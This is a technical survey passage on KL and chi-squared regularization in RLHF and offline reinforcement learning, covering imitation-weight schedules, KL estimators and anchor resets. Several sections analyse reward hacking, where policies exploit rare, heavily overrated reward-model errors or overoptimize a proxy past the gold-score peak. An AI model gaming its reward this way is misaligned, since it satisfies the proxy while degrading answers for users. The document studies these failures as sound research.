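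The ratio π/μ is a natural measure of uncertainty. Among n examples drawn from the anchor, C appears about n/1,000 times, so the squared error of its estimated reward is proportional to 1,000/n. A penalty that grows with π/μ keeps pace with this error, while one that grows with the logarithm of π/μ increases far more slowly.

Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/μ) with

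π/μ + log(π/μ)

The first part comes from the chi-squared divergence and the second from KL. The KL part is needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can push an answer's probability to zero, which would make the reward formula invalid. χPO also clips the resulting reward differences. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, up to a constant, compared with about exp(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, those factors are about 11 and 22,000.

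The main theorem compares χPO's policy with any other policy π′. With n comparisons, the reward lost relative to π′ is at most proportional to

√(C′/n)

where C′ is the average of π′/μ over the answers of π′. The data thus has to cover only the policy that χPO is competing with. For DPO, the known guarantees require data that covers every policy it might choose, and Huang and colleagues give an example in which every β makes DPO either exploit errors or stay too close to the anchor.

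The theorem assumes that preferences follow the usual comparison model, that the compared answers come from the anchor, that the rewards and those implied by the policies are bounded, and that the network can represent the best policy under the combined penalty. The bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Achieving the bound requires a β that depends on C′, which nobody knows in advance.

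The same paper challenges the SFT loss that Zhihan Liu and colleagues derived from caution about the reward. Liu's guarantee relied on a convexity condition that language models don't satisfy. Huang and colleagues show that without that condition, DPO plus an SFT loss can fail even when the data covers a good policy. This is a worst-case result, so it is compatible with Meta's and Nvidia's reports that the loss helped in practice.

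Later theory qualifies the claim that KL is too weak. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) proved in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* that a KL-based method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the data covers only the best policy, even if some preference labels are randomly flipped to protect privacy. But their algorithm also lowers its reward estimates for answers whose rewards are uncertain, and they measure success by reward minus the KL penalty, whereas Huang and colleagues measure reward alone.

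Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, found a similar division in problems with finitely many states and actions and directly observed rewards. On data from the anchor, a method that used its estimates without adjustment could lose a large share of the possible reward when β was small and many actions were rare. A method that subtracted a penalty for uncertainty did not fail in these cases. Liu also notes that in text generation, the best policy under a KL penalty makes each answer at most exp(H/β) times as likely as the anchor does, where H is the largest possible total reward. With H = 1 and β = 0.02, that factor is about 5 × 10²¹, so data from the anchor may contain almost no information about the answers the best policy prefers. These results suggest that a KL penalty works best alongside a separate estimate of uncertainty.

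### When a reward model makes enormous errors

Reverse KL has another weakness, which depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that if the anchor's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, policies exist with arbitrarily high average reward and KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and that each token is added to the text, as in language models. It doesn't require the errors to be independent of the true values.

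Suppose the probability that the reward model overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t³. One answer in a billion is then overrated by at least 1,000 points. A policy that writes such answers 1% of the time gains about 10 points on average, with a KL of about 0.15 nats. It can gain the same 10 points by writing an answer overrated by a million points once in every 100,000 answers, which lowers the KL to about 0.0003 nats. Almost all of its answers stay the same, so their true value hardly changes. If the probability of a large error instead fell as e⁻ᵗ, gaining 10 points in this way would require a KL of about 10 nats, however large the errors.

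Kwa and colleagues leave open whether another penalty would do better. The chi-squared divergence would do better in this example, because the average ratio π/μ rises from about 100,000 to about 100 million as the policy moves to the rarer errors. More generally, the gain from errors under a chi-squared penalty is at most σ√(r − 1), where σ is the errors' standard deviation under the anchor and r is the average ratio. This protection fails if the errors are so heavy-tailed that σ is infinite. The theorem for χPO doesn't cover such errors, since it assumes bounded rewards.

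Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed, the true value instead grows without limit as β approaches zero. Their proof assumes that the errors are independent of the true values, that the true values are light-tailed but unbounded, and that the total reward has a continuous distribution. They doubt that independence holds in practice. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, its errors depend on length, which also affects an answer's true value.

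They then looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the larger model's scores were approximately normal, and so light-tailed. On random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked approximately normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found no way to gain much reward with little KL divergence. Using the best text it found in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But samples can easily miss very rare errors, and results from two models are weak evidence about those that developers use today.

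Training might not find these policies even with heavy tails, because they are only one way to get a high reward. Kwa and colleagues think this failure is more likely when developers hold the KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, because the policy can then gain more from making its rare exploits more extreme than from improving its ordinary answers. Bounding the reward model's scores rules out this failure, whichever divergence the developers use.

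## How strong the imitation term should be, and what it costs once training has converged

Whatever measure of distance a method uses, its imitation term needs a weight. If the weight is too low, the policy is exposed to errors in the critic or reward model. If it is too high, the policy earns less reward. Part of that shortfall is temporary, because a policy held close to the human data learns slowly. The rest is the *asymptotic cost*, the reward still missing after training has converged.

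### The permanent cost in two simple cases

Suppose a critic is correct, and the value of a motor command a falls off quadratically on either side of the best command a\*:

Q(a) = Q(a\*) − c · (a − a\*)²

The policy also pays w · (a − a_D)² for its distance from the logged command a_D. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

a = (c · a\* + w · a_D) / (c + w)

The policy therefore settles at a weighted average of the best command and the logged one. The reward it gives up is

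c · (a\* − a_D)² · [ w / (c + w) ]²

The part before the square brackets is the most the policy could gain by moving from the logged command to the best one. If the logged command is 0, the best is 0.8, and c = 10, then at w = 10 the policy stops at 0.4 and loses a quarter of the possible gain. At w = 1 it reaches 0.73 and loses less than 1%. When w is small, halving it cuts the loss to about a quarter of its previous value, so a light imitation term reduces the gain very little here.

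A KL penalty behaves differently. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the anchor answers correctly with probability 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the anchor's 1-to-9 odds of a right answer by e^(1/β), where β is the penalty's weight. It is right 23% of the time at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5 and 99.96% at β = 0.1.

At β = 1, training stops at 23% because going further would lower the penalized objective. Zhang gives the general rule that a policy falls short of the maximum objective by β times its KL divergence from the policy that maximizes it. In this example the maximum is 0.16. A policy that was always right would score 1 − log 10 = −1.3, which is worse than the anchor's score of 0.1 before training.

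The cost also depends on how rare the right answer is and how much more it earns. To be right half the time, the policy needs a β no higher than

(difference in reward) / log(odds against the right answer under the anchor)

For a reward difference of 1, this limit is 0.46 if the anchor is right 10% of the time, but 0.07 if it is right once in a million attempts. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 is well below both, so the trained policy would give the right answer almost every time. If the right answer earned only 0.01 more than the wrong one, its share would rise from 10% to just 15% at the same β.

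Setting β to zero removes this problem but can introduce another. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes KL regularization as necessary for non-degenerate optimal policies. A very small positive β keeps equally good answers in the anchor's proportions. At β = 0, every mixture of them is equally good, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. In the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a policy trained without the penalty ends up using only the valid strategy that was most likely at the start. Under Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem, the policy would instead keep the anchor's proportions. The two analyses idealize the updates differently, so neither settles what happens in a large network.

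### Schedules, and how much imitation they leave at the end

The clearest measurement of the permanent cost comes from kickstarting, the DeepMind method that AlphaStar's penalty resembles. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a large "student" network with help from a small "teacher" that had already learned the same 30 tasks, which included navigating mazes and playing laser tag. At iteration k the student minimizes

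reinforcement learning loss + λₖ · H(π_teacher ‖ π_student)

where H is the cross-entropy between the two policies in the states that the student visits. For a fixed teacher this differs from forward KL only by a constant, so λₖ is the imitation weight.

The scores below are averages over the tasks, with 100 for human performance. The teacher's final score was 39.7.

| Imitation weight | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
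|---|---|---|
| None (student learns alone) | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 2 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Population search | 39.4 | 56.9 |

After a billion frames, all the kickstarted students looked equally good. By the end, the students with a constant weight were still near their teacher's level and more than 10 points behind the student trained without a teacher. A short trial run would not have shown this gap. Two of the six schedules that faded the weight linearly also finished slightly below the student without a teacher.

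*Population-based training* adjusts the imitation weight during training, so no schedule has to be fixed in advance. Many agents train in parallel, and each periodically compares itself with another chosen at random, copying the other's network and settings if the other is clearly better. Each agent also changes its own settings slightly from time to time, and useful changes spread through the population. The imitation weight found this way had become almost negligible after two billion frames. Three of the hand-made schedules scored higher, but nobody could have known in advance which ones would.

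The search could also discard a bad teacher. In a version with a separate teacher for each task, one teacher had never learned its laser-tag task, and the search quickly cut that teacher's weight to zero. The student still mastered the task, using what it had learned from the teacher of an easier variant.

The main ways of setting the weight leave different amounts of imitation at the end and depend on different things being right.

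| Schedule | Example | Imitation left at the end | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | DQfD, InstructGPT | The full weight | The weight |
| Decaying | DAPG, VPT | Little or none, depending on when training stops | The timing |
| Filtered by value | Nair and colleagues' stacking robot | None where the critic prefers the policy's own action | The critic |
| Normalized | TD3+BC | A fixed proportion of the critic's average value | The proportion, which depends on the data |
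| Adaptive to a KL target | Ziegler and colleagues' text models | Whatever weight holds the chosen distance | The target distance |
| Tuned by population search | Kickstarting | Almost none | The score used to compare agents |

With a KL target, the permanent loss of reward depends on how rarely the anchor gives the good answers. A policy that always gives an answer the anchor gives 10% of the time has a divergence of log 10 = 2.3 nats, and one that always gives a one-in-a-million answer has a divergence of 13.8 nats, however much reward either answer earns.

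Population search worked for kickstarting because the task scores were correct. In RLHF, selecting agents by reward-model score would favor low imitation weights even when the extra score came from exploiting the reward model's errors.

### Relaxing the constraint in offline reinforcement learning

TD3+BC fixes its imitation weight at 0.4 times the critic's average absolute value. Beeson and Montana (2022), in *Improving TD3-BC*, asked whether this constraint could be loosened after training without collecting new data. They trained TD3+BC as usual for a million steps, froze the critic, cut the imitation weight to a fifth of its value, and trained the policy for another 250,000 steps. They reasoned that a critic that had learned accurate values near the data might generalize a little beyond it.

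| Dataset | Original weight throughout | Weight cut after training, critic frozen | Low weight from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 56.6 | 100.1 | 14.8 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 55.2 | 100.5 | 90.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 48.5 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| Walker2d, medium | 83.3 | 89.1 | 5.0 |
| Hopper, expert | 112.0 | 112.4 | 2.9 |

Much of the apparent limit of the medium-quality Hopper data thus came from the imitation term. Extra training at the original weight raised the Hopper score only to 62.5. But using the same low weight from the start ruined learning on several datasets, because the critic then learned from the choices of a policy that had already moved away from the data. Freezing the critic during the second phase also mattered. When it kept training, the score fell from 89.1 to 48.8 on medium Walker2d data and from 112.7 to 3.9 on a mixture of medium and expert Walker2d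 data.

In the motor example from the TD3+BC section, cutting the weight to a fifth moves the policy's command from 0.125 to 0.625, far outside the logged range. This helps only if the trend the critic learned still holds there. It evidently did not on two mixtures of medium and expert data, where the score dropped from 101.6 to 69.3 for Hopper and from 91.5 to 63.0 for HalfCheetah. Beeson and Montana kept the original weight on those datasets and on expert HalfCheetah data, but they discovered the need for this by testing policies in the simulator.

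Zhao, Boney and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that dropping the imitation term when an agent starts interacting with the world can be disastrous, even though the agent can then correct its critic. After offline training with TD3+BC, a weight of zero worked well on Hopper data from a random policy, but performance collapsed immediately on medium-quality data and on the medium-expert mixture. Random data covers many actions, so the critic has some basis for judging whatever the policy tries next. Data from a single competent policy is much narrower, and the first updates can ruin the policy before the agent collects enough new data to correct the critic.

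Their remedy changes the weight α after each episode by

K_P · (average return − target return) + K_D · max(0, average return − latest return)

and keeps it between 0 and 0.4. While the agent is below its target, the first term lowers the weight so that it can improve. A sudden bad episode raises the weight again through the second term. This matched or beat the best hand-picked constant on all but two of twelve walking-robot datasets, where it was slightly worse. On four simulated-hand tasks with expert data, the same algorithm without the adaptive term collapsed at once. The rule needs a target return, which Zhao and colleagues took from an expert agent, and a real task may not come with one.

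Beeson and Montana used a simpler schedule for online training, shrinking the weight exponentially from 0.4 to 0.2 over 245,000 steps. Performance then improved on most tasks with few severe drops, although it stayed unstable on Hopper with medium-expert data for nearly the whole run.

### RLPD: prior data without an imitation term

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) drops the imitation term. Its method, RLPD, starts with an untrained policy and runs soft actor-critic (SAC), the online algorithm that had gained little from recordings in the AWAC experiments. Each training batch is half old data and half new experience. RLPD also trains ten critics, makes many updates per step and, like ReBRAC, applies layer normalization inside each critic.

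Holding the signals inside the critic network to a fixed overall size keeps its output from exceeding the size of the final layer's weights, even for an action far outside the data. The critic can still be wrong about such an action, but it can't assign it an arbitrarily high value. The agent can still try the action and learn its true value.

RLPD matched or beat the best earlier results on 21 tasks, most of which came from methods that used offline training followed by online training. On the door task with a simulated hand, it performed 2.5 times as well as the best earlier method. It also solved all six D4RL mazes in less than a third of the steps allotted to earlier methods.

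RLPD limits extrapolation error with layer normalization in the critic instead of an imitation term. When Ball and colleagues reduced the hand data to 22 human demonstrations, RLPD still did better than earlier methods, but without layer normalization it made no progress on any of the three tasks. RLPD also failed when trained only on old data, so it can't replace TD3+BC when the agent can't collect new experience.

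An RLPD agent also starts out incompetent. It typically overtook the pre-trained methods within about 10,000 steps, which is quick in a simulator but might be unacceptable on a machine that can injure someone. Even so, *SERL* (2024), a software package for training physical robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added an offline phase of a million updates before practice begins.

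### The KL penalty and the true score in RLHF

Relaxing the penalty in RLHF raises the reward model's score, but the goal is answers that people would rate highly. Collecting human ratings throughout training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, and then trained policies against the proxies.

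As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The score peaks at log d = a/b − 1. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, so the safe distance seemed to depend more on the reward model than on the policy.

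Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty made the policy stop at a smaller divergence, much as ending the run earlier would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. On this evidence, a KL penalty prevents over-optimization only by limiting how far the policy moves.

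They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. It also comes from GPT-3-era models trained with one algorithm, PPO, which already limits the size of each update. Changing the form of the penalty may do more than changing its strength. He et al. added a second KL penalty to PPO, toward the current policy, and got higher reward at a given distance from the SFT model. A separate language model preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 88% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary PPO. That experiment had no gold score, though, so it doesn't directly contradict the 2022 finding.

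Studies from 2026 differ on the best coefficient, partly because they cover different ranges and tasks. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) repeated the gold-score design with an online version of DPO. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 Elo points. The gold score improved along with the proxy, so the larger β had been limiting real gains. The improvement was not entirely steady, and the experiment did not identify a divergence beyond which training becomes unsafe.

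*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested three values of the coefficient β and got the strongest final results with the middle one, 0.03. A larger value restricted the updates, and a smaller one made the gains less stable. The experiment changed the weight of an exploration bonus along with β, so the differences aren't due to β alone.

A small penalty that fades may also help when a program checks the answers. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a language model learned to write database queries. A run with a β of 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that ended about 2 percentage points more accurate than a run with no penalty. Without the penalty, the policy lost most of its randomness within 40 steps and stopped improving. As in VPT, the term seems to have preserved varied behavior while the policy was still learning.

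### The same β in different programs

A coefficient is comparable between papers only if it multiplies the same thing. Programs estimate KL from the tokens that the policy happens to write, and three estimators are common. With ρ for the anchor's probability of the token divided by the policy's, they are

k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ · (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

In the earlier example, the policy gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5 and the anchor gives them 0.8 and 0.2, so the true KL is 0.22.

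| Estimator | First token | Second token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.47 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| k2 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| k3 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

k3 looks like the best choice, since it has the right average, varies less than k1 and is never negative. But training uses the gradient, and an estimator with the right value can have the wrong gradient.

InstructGPT subtracts k1 from the reward, which gives the correct gradient. Some programs instead put the estimate directly into the loss and differentiate it. With k1, the resulting gradient averages to zero, because it pushes every sampled token's probability in the same direction and probabilities must sum to one. The term then adds only noise, whatever the value of β. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of forward KL, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows, while differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient for reverse KL, even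 though k2's value is wrong. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. These results hold when the policy trains on fresh samples of its own.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, using β values from 0.05 to 1.

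| Estimator and position | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | Stable |

k3 in the loss is the version that GRPO made popular. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward did better than this version by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for the 7-billion-parameter model, and by 16% and 4% for the other. A GRPO run and an InstructGPT-style run with the same β therefore differ in more than their algorithm, because one penalizes forward KL and the other reverse KL.

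In both stable versions, lower values of β gave higher scores. The reward checked the final answer, so stronger penalties made the policy worse at the task itself. But when the policy trained on samples from much older copies of itself, training was unstable without a penalty, and a β of 0.005 in either stable version steadied it.

Many programs also clip the log-ratio so that a few extreme samples don't dominate an update. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that a lower clipping threshold reduces sampling noise but changes the objective, which introduces an error that more data doesn't remove. With a threshold of 5, an answer that is 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the anchor gets the same penalty as one that is 148 times as likely. The penalty therefore stops growing for the answers on which the reward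 model has the least data.

### When lost reward is not a cost

A policy that stops at 23% right answers has lost real performance if the reward checks answers correctly. When the reward comes from a model, the size of the loss depends on that model's errors.

Gao and colleagues work through the mildest case, in which the proxy score is the true value plus independent noise and both follow normal distributions. Among answers with a given proxy score, the true value then rises by

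Var(true value) / [ Var(true value) + Var(noise) ]

for every extra point of proxy score. If the two variances are equal, each point of proxy score given up to the imitation term costs half a point of true value. The penalty still has a cost, but the proxy exaggerates it twofold. Under this model, however, more optimization would always help, and their experiments showed the gold score falling after its peak. Past the peak, giving up proxy score raises true value, so what looks like the asymptotic cost of the penalty is a benefit.

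Tang and colleagues offer a way to bound how misleading the proxy can be. If the reward model's training data came from the anchor, the policy's average proxy reward differs from its true reward by at most

√(average of π/μ over the policy's answers) · (reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data)

In the earlier example, the anchor has a 10% chance of giving the right answer. If the error is 0.1, the bound is 0.11 at β = 1 and 0.32 at β = 0.1. Lowering β raises the average proxy reward from 0.23 to almost 1, so the policy must have improved. If the anchor gave the right answer only once in a thousand attempts, the proxy reward at β = 0.1 would still reach 0.96, but the bound would be 3. Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 3 guarantees nothing, and the whole apparent gain could be an error.

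How far a policy can usefully move should therefore depend on how much preference data the reward model had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. It is roughly

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(pM) } )

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A budget of K nats is enough to pick the best of about e^K answers, but the comparisons can identify the best only among answers they cover. If pM is 1,000, divergence beyond about 7 nats brings no further true gain, whatever happens to the proxy score. A thousand times as much data would raise the useful budget to about 14 nats and the largest possible gain by only 41%.

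Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of this formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the preference labels had no noise, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gold reward, though log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training policies, so the exact budget may not carry over to reinforcement learning. If the logarithmic relationship does, collecting ten times as many comparisons would allow only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

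## What to hold the policy close to when the demonstrations or the supervised model are poor

The reward lost to a given imitation weight depends on the anchor. In the previous section's example, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, an anchor that is right 10% of the time leads to a policy that is right 45% of the time at β = 0.5. If the anchor is right only 0.1% of the time, the policy reaches only 0.7%.

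Lowering β to 0.15 would lift the second policy to 44%, but training could then multiply the odds of an answer by nearly 800, instead of by about 7.4. The odds of a wrong answer that the reward model overrates by a point would rise just as much. A better anchor makes right answers more common without increasing the effect of the reward model's errors.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) treats the anchor as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. If the prior gives the right answer almost no probability, weak evidence will barely raise it. The robotics paper *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) likewise warns that a KL constraint toward a suboptimal prior can severely restrict the policy.

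### Clones that are most confident where they have no data

A clone can copy the demonstrations well and still be a bad anchor elsewhere. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied robot policies that output a bell curve over motor commands, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For a policy with these values and a clone with μ₀ and σ₀, the reverse KL is

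log(σ₀/σ) + [ σ² + (μ − μ₀)² ] / (2σ₀²) − ½

The clone's variance, σ₀², is in the denominator, so the penalty is very large when the clone is very confident. Suppose the policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean differs from the clone's by 0.5.

| Clone's standard deviation | KL penalty | Pull on an action 0.5 away from the clone's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 50 |
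| 0.01 | about 1,300 | 5,000 |

Rudner and colleagues found that a cloned policy became more certain in states unlike any in the demonstrations, where it should have been less certain. Ordinary cloning trains the network only to fit the recorded states, and the policy's variance collapsed toward zero away from them. The penalty for departing from the clone was therefore strongest where the clone's actions were worst.

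One experiment fixed a clone's mean at a level that earned 60% of the best possible return and lowered only its variance, from 0.01 to 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalties and gradients exploded and returns stagnated or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

Setting a minimum variance prevents the overflow but still pulls the policy toward bad actions in unfamiliar states, and averaging several networks did not fully prevent the collapse. The team instead used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that compares each new state with the recorded ones and becomes less certain the less similar they are. The policy then follows the expert near the demonstrations and explores more freely elsewhere.

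With 25 demonstrations, a simulated hand learned to open a door with a stable 90% success rate in 100,000 interactions. AWAC needed four times as many interactions. In another test on the door task, the anchors all had the same mean but different variances. Policies trained with the neural networks' variances reached at most 20% success and later got worse, while those trained with the Gaussian process's variance reached nearly 100%. On HalfCheetah, one demonstration worked as well as fifteen.

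The method gets slower as the dataset grows. With 15,000 recorded steps, each round of HalfCheetah training took 47 seconds instead of 12. A language model's pretraining data is far too large for this exact method, and language models choose among tokens instead of outputting a normal distribution. But an anchor's confidence away from its data could still matter for language models, as well as its average quality.

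### Choosing the data before cloning it

If the recordings mix good and bad behavior, developers can clone only the good part. AlphaStar's developers did this by fine-tuning their clone on winning games by strong players. *Keep Doing What Worked* (Siegel, Springenberg et al., 2020) automates the choice for offline reinforcement learning. It keeps a snippet of recorded behavior if the snippet's rewards, plus the critic's estimate for the state where it ends, at least match the critic's estimate for the current policy. It then clones these snippets and trains the policy to maximize the critic's value while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the clone.

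Suppose one recorded answer in a thousand is right, and a filter keeps every right answer but discards 99% of the wrong ones. Filtering raises the clone's share of right answers from 0.1% to 9%. At β = 0.5, the trained policy is then right 43% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the filter.

AWAC uses advantages to weight the policy's own cloning loss, whereas Siegel and colleagues use them to train an anchor that the policy can then improve on. Their filter resembles the Q-filter, but it applies to the anchor's training data.

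One test of the method used data from five earlier training runs of a simulated Hopper robot, some of which had learned a poor way of jumping. A policy cloned from all the data spread its probability over conflicting behaviors, and learning succeeded only when the anchor was fitted to filtered data. On a real robot arm, the original training had taken more than 200 hours to learn the hardest of seven block-handling tasks. The method relearned all seven from the logs of that training in less than 12 hours. In simulation, it also learned to move a block to the center or a corner of the workspace, which none of the recorded runs had tried to do.

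The filter becomes stricter as the policy improves, so the anchor moves during training. But the anchor still learns only from recorded actions, which limits how far it can move. The main risk is an inaccurate critic. If it overrates the current policy, the filter discards useful examples. *Behavioral Priors and Dynamics Models* (2021) found that for one HalfCheetah dataset, weighting examples by the total reward of their trajectory worked better than using a critic.

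*Expert or Not?* (Asadulaev, Karray and Takac, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how good a dataset is before training on it. The measure is based on how different the recorded actions are from random ones, taking a critic's values into account. On three simulated robots, it predicted the combined performance of several offline algorithms better than average reward or average Q-value did. Computing it took about 10,000 updates on one consumer graphics card. The paper also tests twelve imitation weights for TD3+BC. Less imitation helped on poor data, but on good data it made no difference or did harm. The measure could therefore help developers choose a weight, though it scores the dataset as a whole and doesn't identify which examples to remove.

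### Letting the anchor follow the policy

Filtering requires some good behavior in the data. Another approach is to replace the anchor with the improved policy and continue training. The closed form shows what this does when the reward stays the same and each round of training converges. The first round gives a policy proportional to μ · exp(r/β). If that policy becomes the next anchor, the second round multiplies it by exp(r/β) again. After n rounds, the policy is proportional to

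μ · exp( n · r / β )

Keeping the original anchor and dividing the imitation weight by n would give the same policy. The table continues the example of an anchor that is right once in a thousand attempts.

| Rounds at β = 0.5 | Equivalent β with the original anchor | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 96% |

A wrong answer that the reward model overrates becomes more likely in the same way. After enough rounds, the policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, however rare it was under the original anchor.

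A moving average of the policy replaces the anchor gradually. *EMA Policy Gradient* gives equations for this case when the reward pulls the policy steadily in one direction. At each step, the penalty closes a fraction a of the gap between policy and anchor, and the anchor's update closes a fraction b. The policy settles at a constant speed, which is b/(a + b) of its speed without a penalty, or a tenth when a = 0.09 and b = 0.01. With a fixed anchor, b is zero and the policy eventually stops. A moving anchor limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it goes. If the penalty is so strong that a exceeds 2 − b, the policy overshoots the anchor by more each time and training becomes unstable.

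*SelfBC* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) modified TD3+BC to pull the policy toward a moving average of its own past versions, starting from a policy trained to stay near a clone of the data. Across twelve walking-robot datasets, SelfBC's average score was 94.1, compared with 82.7 for TD3+BC and 92.9 for ReBRAC. On the six datasets without expert data, SelfBC scored 83.2, TD3+BC 63.1 and ReBRAC 79.4.

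When the anchor moved faster, the policy moved away from the data faster, and scores fell once it had gone too far. Liu and colleagues derived a bound under which each new anchor should nearly always be better than the last. However, the bound subtracts a term for the anchor's distance from the data, which they treat as constant within each update. This term can grow from one update to the next, so the guarantee weakens as the anchor moves away from the data.

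They also trained five policies at once and pulled each toward the average action of all five anchors. On medium-quality Walker2d data, this raised the score from 85.7 to 100.0 and cut the standard deviation between runs from 17.9 to 1.4. A single policy started from a hand-picked initial policy scored 99.1, so the extra anchors seem mainly to protect against a bad initial policy. Averaging reduces errors that differ between anchors, but not drift they all share.

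### Resetting the anchor of a language model

With DPO, there is another reason to update the anchor. Once the policy favors the preferred answer over the rejected one much more strongly than the anchor does, the DPO loss becomes nearly flat. If both answers have become less likely by then, further training does little to reverse this. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) proposes replacing the anchor with a copy of the current policy every few dozen or few hundred steps, or with a blend of the two at every step. Right after a copy, the two models are identical, so the loss is no longer flat.

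On AlpacaEval 2, a test of answers to instructions, a Llama 3 base model with 8 billion parameters had a win rate of 18.2% with ordinary DPO, after a correction for answer length. Blending raised it to 27.3% and periodic copying to 27.7%. But with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the blended version lost more comparisons than it won against ordinary DPO, on both dialogue and summarization.

Gorbatovski and colleagues deliberately allowed more drift. At small distances from the SFT model, the old and new methods produced answers of similar quality. At larger distances, ordinary DPO got worse sooner, while the policy with updated anchors could move further and reached a higher peak in quality. Lowering β alone did not achieve this. In the closed form, resetting the anchor is equivalent to lowering β, so the advantage probably comes from the path that training takes before it converges. GPT-4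 judged all these comparisons, so a drift toward answers that GPT-4 overrates would have looked like an improvement.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) contrasts this approach with methods that remove the anchor to save memory. It cites evidence that without an anchor, the policy can assign extreme probabilities and degenerate badly.

In long reasoning runs, the anchor is reset because learning can stop if it stays fixed. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the accumulated KL from a fixed anchor dominates the objective after a few hundred steps. Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes ProRL, a recipe that used a KL coefficient of only 0.0001 and still needed resets. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the team copied the current model into the anchor and cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients. They kept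 the KL penalty because their starting model could already reason coherently, and they thought the case for removing it applied mostly to base models without fine-tuning.

Over eight consecutive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. One reset restored its coding performance after a sharp fall. The team also changed the training data, the reward and the number of sampled answers between runs, so these gains don't measure the effect of the resets alone. In the third run, after the first reset, the model began repeating its answers without ending them. The team corrected this by adding a penalty to the reward.

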